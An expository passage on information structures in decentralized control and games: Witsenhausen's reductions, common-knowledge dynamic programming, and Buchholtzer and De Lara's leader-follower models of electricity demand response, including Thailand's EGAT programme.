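For static problems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, Radner had proved that the best rules are linear, and that rules which no agent can improve alone are also jointly optimal. The reduction extends the result on linear rules to partially nested systems. Simpson and Yüksel point out, however, that the reduction has to change whenever the earlier agents' strategies change. It also fails if controller 2 cannot see x0, because he then cannot calculate u1.

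Witsenhausen's later reduction, published in 1988, does not need nested information. It changes the probabilities instead of the readings. In the 1968 problem, pretend that y is a standard normal variable independent of x0, and multiply the cost by the ratio of the true density of y to the pretended one:

exp(x1y − x1²/2).

If x1 = 5, for example, this weight is about 270,000 at y = 5 and practically zero at y = −5. The weight exactly corrects for the wrong distribution, so every pair of rules has the same expected cost as before. Controller 2's reading is now part of Nature, and the information is static whatever rule controller 1 uses.

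In the static form, the cost is no longer quadratic or convex in u1, so Radner's theorem does not apply and linear rules need not be optimal. Zhu and Başar still use this form to prove that optimal rules exist for chains of any length, and Telsang and colleagues use it to derive their equation for controller 1.

The reduction requires a single reference distribution with respect to which every possible distribution of the reading has a density. With finitely many readings, the uniform distribution always works. With a continuum of readings, there may be no such reference distribution. For example, if controller 2 sees a real number u1 exactly, the distribution of his reading is concentrated at u1. The reference distribution would then have to give positive probability to every real number, which is impossible.

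In *Sequential Stochastic Control (Single or Multi-Agent) Problems Nearly Admit Change of Measures*, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2021) get around this by adding a little Gaussian noise to each reading. They prove that the resulting change in the optimal cost can be made as small as one wishes if the cost is bounded and continuous in the actions and the action sets are convex. This is surprising because small changes in information can often make the optimal cost jump. Simpson and Yüksel extend both reductions to causal systems with a variable order. For systems that are only playable, they find that any such reduction still involves the agents' strategies, which makes it much less useful.

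### A designer who chooses the rules

Witsenhausen also found a way to restore dynamic programming. In the standard form, an imaginary designer chooses the agents' strategies one after another before anything happens. She knows the model and remembers the strategies she has chosen, but she learns nothing about what Nature does. Her information is therefore classical, even if the agents' is not. At each step she chooses a whole strategy instead of a single action, and the rest of the problem depends on her earlier choices only through the probability distribution they have produced.

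In the 1968 problem, the designer's choice for controller 1 determines a distribution Q for x1. Let e(Q) be the smallest expected squared error with which controller 2 can then guess x1 from y. Let W²(P, Q) be the smallest mean squared movement that turns the distribution P of x0 into Q. The minimum cost is

min over Q of k²W²(P, Q) + e(Q).

Wu and Verdú study the problem in this form, which connects it with the theory of optimal transport. The formula expresses the trade-off concisely, but it requires minimizing over all distributions with finite variance. With linear rules, all the distributions are normal, so the variance describes them completely. Zhu and Başar use this to reduce their chains of controllers to dynamic programming with a single number as the state.

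When agents share some information, they can coordinate on it. Nayyar and Teneketzis define the common knowledge at step t as the intersection of the current and future agents' fields:

C_t = I_t ∩ I_(t+1) ∩ … ∩ I_T.

As t increases, the intersection includes fewer fields, so C_t ⊂ C_(t+1). Common knowledge is therefore never lost, even if the agents' own information is. This makes it possible to choose, for each possible value of the common knowledge, a rule that converts the rest of agent t's information into an action, and to solve for these rules by working backwards from the last agent. Nayyar and Teneketzis prove that this works for every finite sequential team.

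For example, suppose Alice sees two coins and chooses between two actions, and Bob then sees the first coin and her action. Their common knowledge when she acts is the first coin. The designer in the standard form has to compare 2⁴ = 16 strategies for Alice. A designer who uses the common knowledge can treat heads and tails on the first coin separately, and in each case compare only 2² = 4 rules for how she responds to the second coin.

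An earlier version of this approach used common information, such as readings that all controllers receive after a delay. It required part of the agents' information to be nested over time. The definition with intersections does not require this nesting.

If the system is classical, the fields form a chain and C_t equals I_t. No private information remains for a rule to depend on, and the method becomes ordinary dynamic programming. The 1968 problem is at the other extreme. An event in both I_1 and I_2 would have to depend only on x0 and also only on x0 + u1 + v. With x0 fixed, changing u1 can give the sum any value, so the event must be ∅ or H. The controllers therefore have no common knowledge when controller 1 acts, and the designer still has to choose controller 1's whole rule at once.

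## An electricity supplier and its customers

The two controllers in the previous section shared one cost, but an electricity supplier and its customers have different objectives. Demand response is any arrangement that gets customers to adjust their consumption to prices or other incentives. In *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling*, Thomas Buchholtzer and Michel De Lara use information fields to describe these arrangements, which usually have a leader (the supplier) and a follower (the customer).

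### One price and 365 choices

In the main example, a supplier sets a peak price and an off-peak price at the start of the year. Each day, the household needs an amount of electricity that depends on outside conditions such as the weather, and it chooses how much of that amount to use in peak hours. The supplier is a player with one agent, numbered 0, and the household is a player with agents 1 to 365.

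Nature has three parts. We write F_c for the field of events about the supplier's production cost, F_w for events about how much the household dislikes shifting its consumption, and F_t for events about its need on day t. The supplier knows only its own cost, so I_0 = F_c. For the household, Buchholtzer and De Lara give two possibilities (trivial factors omitted, as before):

- I_t = F_w ⊗ F_t ⊗ 𝒰_0, if it knows its dislike of shifting, today's need and the prices;
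- I_t = F_w ⊗ F_1 ⊗ … ⊗ F_t ⊗ 𝒰_0, if it also remembers the needs of all earlier days.

Neither gives the household perfect recall, because neither includes its own past consumption choices. Perfect recall requires I_(t−1) ∨ 𝒰_(t−1) ⊂ I_t from day 2 on. To satisfy this, we can add the missing actions to the larger field:

I_t = F_w ⊗ F_1 ⊗ … ⊗ F_t ⊗ 𝒰_0 ⊗ 𝒰_1 ⊗ … ⊗ 𝒰_(t−1).

The supplier acts only once, so it has perfect recall automatically.

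In this example, forgetting past needs does not raise the household's costs. Each day's cost depends only on that day's need, that day's choice and the prices, so the smallest field is sufficient. A battery would change this, because yesterday's charging determines how much electricity is available today. Like the reservoir manager, a household that remembers its past needs could work out the charge from its plan, but one that knows only today's need would have to read the charge from a gauge.

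### What recall costs and saves

Memory makes a strategy longer to write down. Suppose there are only three days, prices are fixed, and each day the household sees one binary signal (high or low need) and makes one binary choice (peak or off-peak). With perfect recall, the household's information field on day 3 has 2³ × 2² = 32 atoms, one for each combination of three signals and two earlier choices.

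| What the household knows | Atoms on days 1, 2 and 3 | Pure strategies | Probabilities in a behavioural strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| today's signal | 2, 2, 2 | 2⁶ = 64 | 6 |
| all signals so far | 2, 4, 8 | 2¹⁴ = 16,384 | 14 |
| all signals so far and its own past choices | 2, 8, 32 | 2⁴² ≈ 4.4 trillion | 42 |

A mixed strategy for the household with perfect recall needs 2⁴² − 1 probabilities. By Kuhn's theorem, 42 are enough.

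This comparison exaggerates the saving because, as in the example with the desk, many plans lead to the same choices. A household that follows its plan meets only 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 of the 42 atoms, so it can respond to the signals in only 2¹⁴ different ways. Even if we merge the plans that give the same responses, a mixed strategy needs 16,383 probabilities, still far more than 42.

Perfect recall makes it possible to replace every mixed strategy with separate daily draws, but a behavioural strategy then requires 42 probabilities, compared with 14 when only the signals are remembered.

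Perfect recall gives 2(4^T − 1)/3 atoms in total over T days. For a year this is about 4 × 10²¹⁹, compared with 730 for a household that knows only today's signal. Even a behavioural strategy is impossible to write out in full, so a practical method has to summarise the past, for instance by the battery's charge.

### Leaders and followers in terms of fields

The slides by Heymann and colleagues use fields to describe four standard situations from economics. Economists call the two sides the principal and the agent, but we call them the leader ℓ and the follower f to avoid confusion with Witsenhausen's agents. Each side acts once, and we let Nature consist of the follower's private information.

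| Situation | Leader's field | Follower's field |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg leadership: the follower may see what the leader did | I_ℓ ⊂ F | I_f ⊂ F ⊗ 𝒰_ℓ |
| Moral hazard: the leader cannot see the follower's action | I_ℓ ⊂ F | I_f ⊂ F ⊗ 𝒰_ℓ |
| Adverse selection: only the follower knows the private information | I_ℓ ⊂ 𝒰_f | F ⊂ I_f |
| Signalling: the follower's action may reveal it | I_ℓ = 𝒰_f | F ⊂ I_f |

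The first two rows are identical because a leader who acts first can never see the follower's action. The difficulty in an insurance contract is that the company cannot make a later payment depend on the customer's care. We would model this by giving the company a second agent, who pays claims after the customer has acted and whose information field includes the accident but not the customer's care.

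In the signalling case, the follower acts first if I_f = F. If the follower also sees something of the leader's action, each has to wait for the other, so the model is not causal.

The electricity example combines Stackelberg leadership with adverse selection. The household sees the prices, but the supplier does not see how much the household dislikes shifting its consumption.

### Knowing what the other player wants

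To predict how the household will respond to a price, the supplier needs to know what the household can observe and what it is trying to achieve. Buchholtzer and De Lara therefore add a separate layer, which they call the player's data. It consists of the player's objective function and her way of evaluating risk, which is usually an expected value under her beliefs about Nature. They assume that everybody knows the agents, actions and fields, but leave open who knows whose data.

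In a Nash equilibrium, a player can use her own data and the other player's strategy to check that her strategy is a best response. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader also needs the follower's data, because she chooses her strategy by predicting the follower's best response.

In the paper, the household needs a fixed amount of electricity and has no other supplier, so the supplier could raise both prices without limit. We therefore change the payoffs for a numerical example. Suppose the peak price is fixed at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour and the supplier chooses only the off-peak price p. Production costs 24 cents at peak and 5 cents off-peak. The household needs one kilowatt-hour a day, and shifting it off-peak costs the household w cents in inconvenience, so it shifts if p + w is less than 30.

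If the supplier knows that w = 4, it charges 26 cents and earns 21, assuming the household shifts when indifferent. Without a shift it would earn 6. If it knows that w = 10, it charges 20 cents and earns 15. If it considers both values equally likely, charging 26 earns 13.5 on average and charging 20 earns 15, so it charges 20. Knowing w would raise its average profit from 15 to 18. A household with w = 4 benefits from the supplier not knowing w, since its total cost is 24 cents instead of 30.

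Nash equilibrium allows many more prices. When w = 4, the household can threaten not to shift unless the off-peak price is at most 15 cents. The supplier's best response is to charge 15 cents and earn 10, so the household never has to carry out the threat. If the supplier charged 20 cents, refusing to shift would cost the household 30 cents instead of 24. Similar threats support every price from 11 to 26 cents. A Stackelberg leader ignores such threats because it expects a best response to any price it sets.

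At 26 cents the household is indifferent, so the price depends on how the supplier, as leader, expects it to break the tie. An optimistic leader expects the household to choose, among its best responses, the one that is best for the leader, and most of the literature on such problems assumes this. A pessimistic leader expects the one that is worst for the leader. It would charge slightly less than 26 cents, but no such price is optimal, because it could always charge a little more and still stay below 26. Buchholtzer and De Lara also allow the leader to weight the two cases by a probability of cooperation.

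Their definition of equilibrium needs a small correction here. It requires an optimistic leader's strategy but allows any best response by the follower. A price of 26 cents and a household that does not shift therefore count as an equilibrium, even though the supplier chose that price only because it expected a shift. The definition should also require the follower to choose the response the leader relied on.

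A more serious problem concerns private information. Buchholtzer and De Lara represent a player's knowledge of her own type as a belief that gives probability 1 to the true value. Suppose that w is really 10 and the supplier still considers 4 and 10 equally likely. The household's best responses are calculated with its own belief, so they do not restrict what it would do if w were 4. An optimistic supplier could assume that a household with w = 4 would shift at any price. It would charge 30 cents and expect to earn (25 + 6)/2 = 15.5, although no household would shift at that price. Anyone who saw the household's belief in the data would also learn the true w.

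We can avoid both problems by giving the household a belief under which both values of w are possible. The household still learns the true value, because its field includes F_w. Its strategy must then be a best response for each value. The supplier needs to know only the form of the household's cost function, and can use its own belief about w.

### Assumptions that other models leave unstated

Buchholtzer and De Lara rewrite several published models of electricity pricing in this form. The original papers usually state them as bilevel optimisation problems, in which the constraints of the supplier's problem include the solution of the customers' problem. The bilevel formulation makes it easy to overlook what the supplier has to know.

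A 2019 model by Alekseeva and colleagues implicitly assumes that the supplier knows how reluctant its customers are to change their habits. It does not specify what the customers believe about the supplier's costs, but this omission is harmless because the customers see the prices, and the costs affect them only through those prices. A 2021 model by Brotcorne and colleagues implicitly assumes that both sides assign the same probabilities to the weather scenarios. A 2009 model by Carrión and colleagues relies on the unstated assumption that the retailer knows how reluctant its customers are to switch supplier. Kovács (2019) states explicitly that the retailer knows its customers' parameters.

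The application's main contribution is a uniform way to state such assumptions and compare them across models by writing out the fields and the data.

### Thailand's programme

The final part of the paper models a real programme in which the Electricity Generating Authority of Thailand (EGAT) pays for reductions in demand instead of changing its prices. Only companies and buildings can take part. At the start of the year they register how much they could save, for a fixed reward per unit. Each day EGAT forecasts the next day's demand, and if the expected demand is too high, it asks for a reduction of a specified total amount. Two regional distributors, called load aggregators, choose which participants to call and give each one a target.

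According to Tantisanghirun (2025), in *THAILAND's AI-Driven Energy Innovation*, the 2022–2023 pilot covered 50 megawatts of large commercial and industrial users. They received notice by 5 p.m. the day before each three-hour event, with up to six events a month. The total reduction was about 3.7 million kilowatt-hours, equivalent to about 25 events at the full 50 megawatts.

Buchholtzer and De Lara leave out the aggregators and build the model in three steps. The entries for several periods are upper limits on what an agent may know on day t.

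| Model | EGAT's field | A company's field |
|---|---|---|
| One company, one period | its own costs | its own type and the target |
| One company, several periods | its own costs; outside conditions, targets and consumption up to day t − 1 | its own type; outside conditions and its own consumption up to day t − 1; targets up to day t |
| Several companies, several periods | the same, with every company's past consumption | the same, with every company's past consumption |

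In the one-period model, EGAT chooses a target u_ℓ and the company chooses its consumption u_f. With a baseline B and a reward r per unit, the company receives

r · min{u_ℓ, B − u_f}.

The target therefore caps the reduction that EGAT pays for. Under the formula, a company also pays if it uses more than its baseline, although the programme as described offers only rewards.

The second step adds time. EGAT becomes a player with one agent per day, and its target can respond to what the company did earlier. Because the fields are only upper limits, the model guarantees a workable order of play but not memory. If each agent knows everything that the limits allow, both players have perfect recall. The paper also permits trivial fields for everyone, in which case the company no longer sees the target and so is not a follower by the paper's definition.

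With several companies, the upper limit lets each see what all the others consumed, which is more than perfect recall requires. The strategies printed for this model depend on the whole year's conditions and, for the companies, on the whole year's targets, which the information fields rule out because nobody can observe future days.

The third model still has only one target per day, whereas the programme gives each participant its own. EGAT's action could instead be a list of targets, with each company seeing only its own entry. The paper's statement that the aggregators choose whom to call also conflicts with the reason for leaving them out, which was that they merely pass on messages. If they choose, they are agents and need fields of their own. *Smart Contracts-Based Demand Response Bidding Mechanism to Enhance the Load Aggregator Model* describes them as forwarding EGAT's signal to their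 customers, which fits the simpler model better. It also reports that the national energy regulator announces the incentive rates, which supports treating the reward as given.

Some of these fields depend on policy decisions that Thailand has yet to make. In the presentation *Thailand's Vehicle-to-Grid Development Program*, Chardgaroon (2026) describes EGAT's plans to include electric cars that can return power to the grid, and calls for clear rules on access to smart-meter data. Such rules would determine which customers' past consumption each agent's field includes. Chardgaroon adds that the incentives and prices for these new resources still have to be worked out.

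Buchholtzer and De Lara do not calculate an equilibrium for the Thai programme or test the model on data from the pilot. The reformulation does not make the problems faster to solve, because the supplier still has to optimise over its own strategies while predicting its customers' best responses. Heymann and colleagues say in their slides that it is an open question when games in this form can be solved by working backwards from the last decision.
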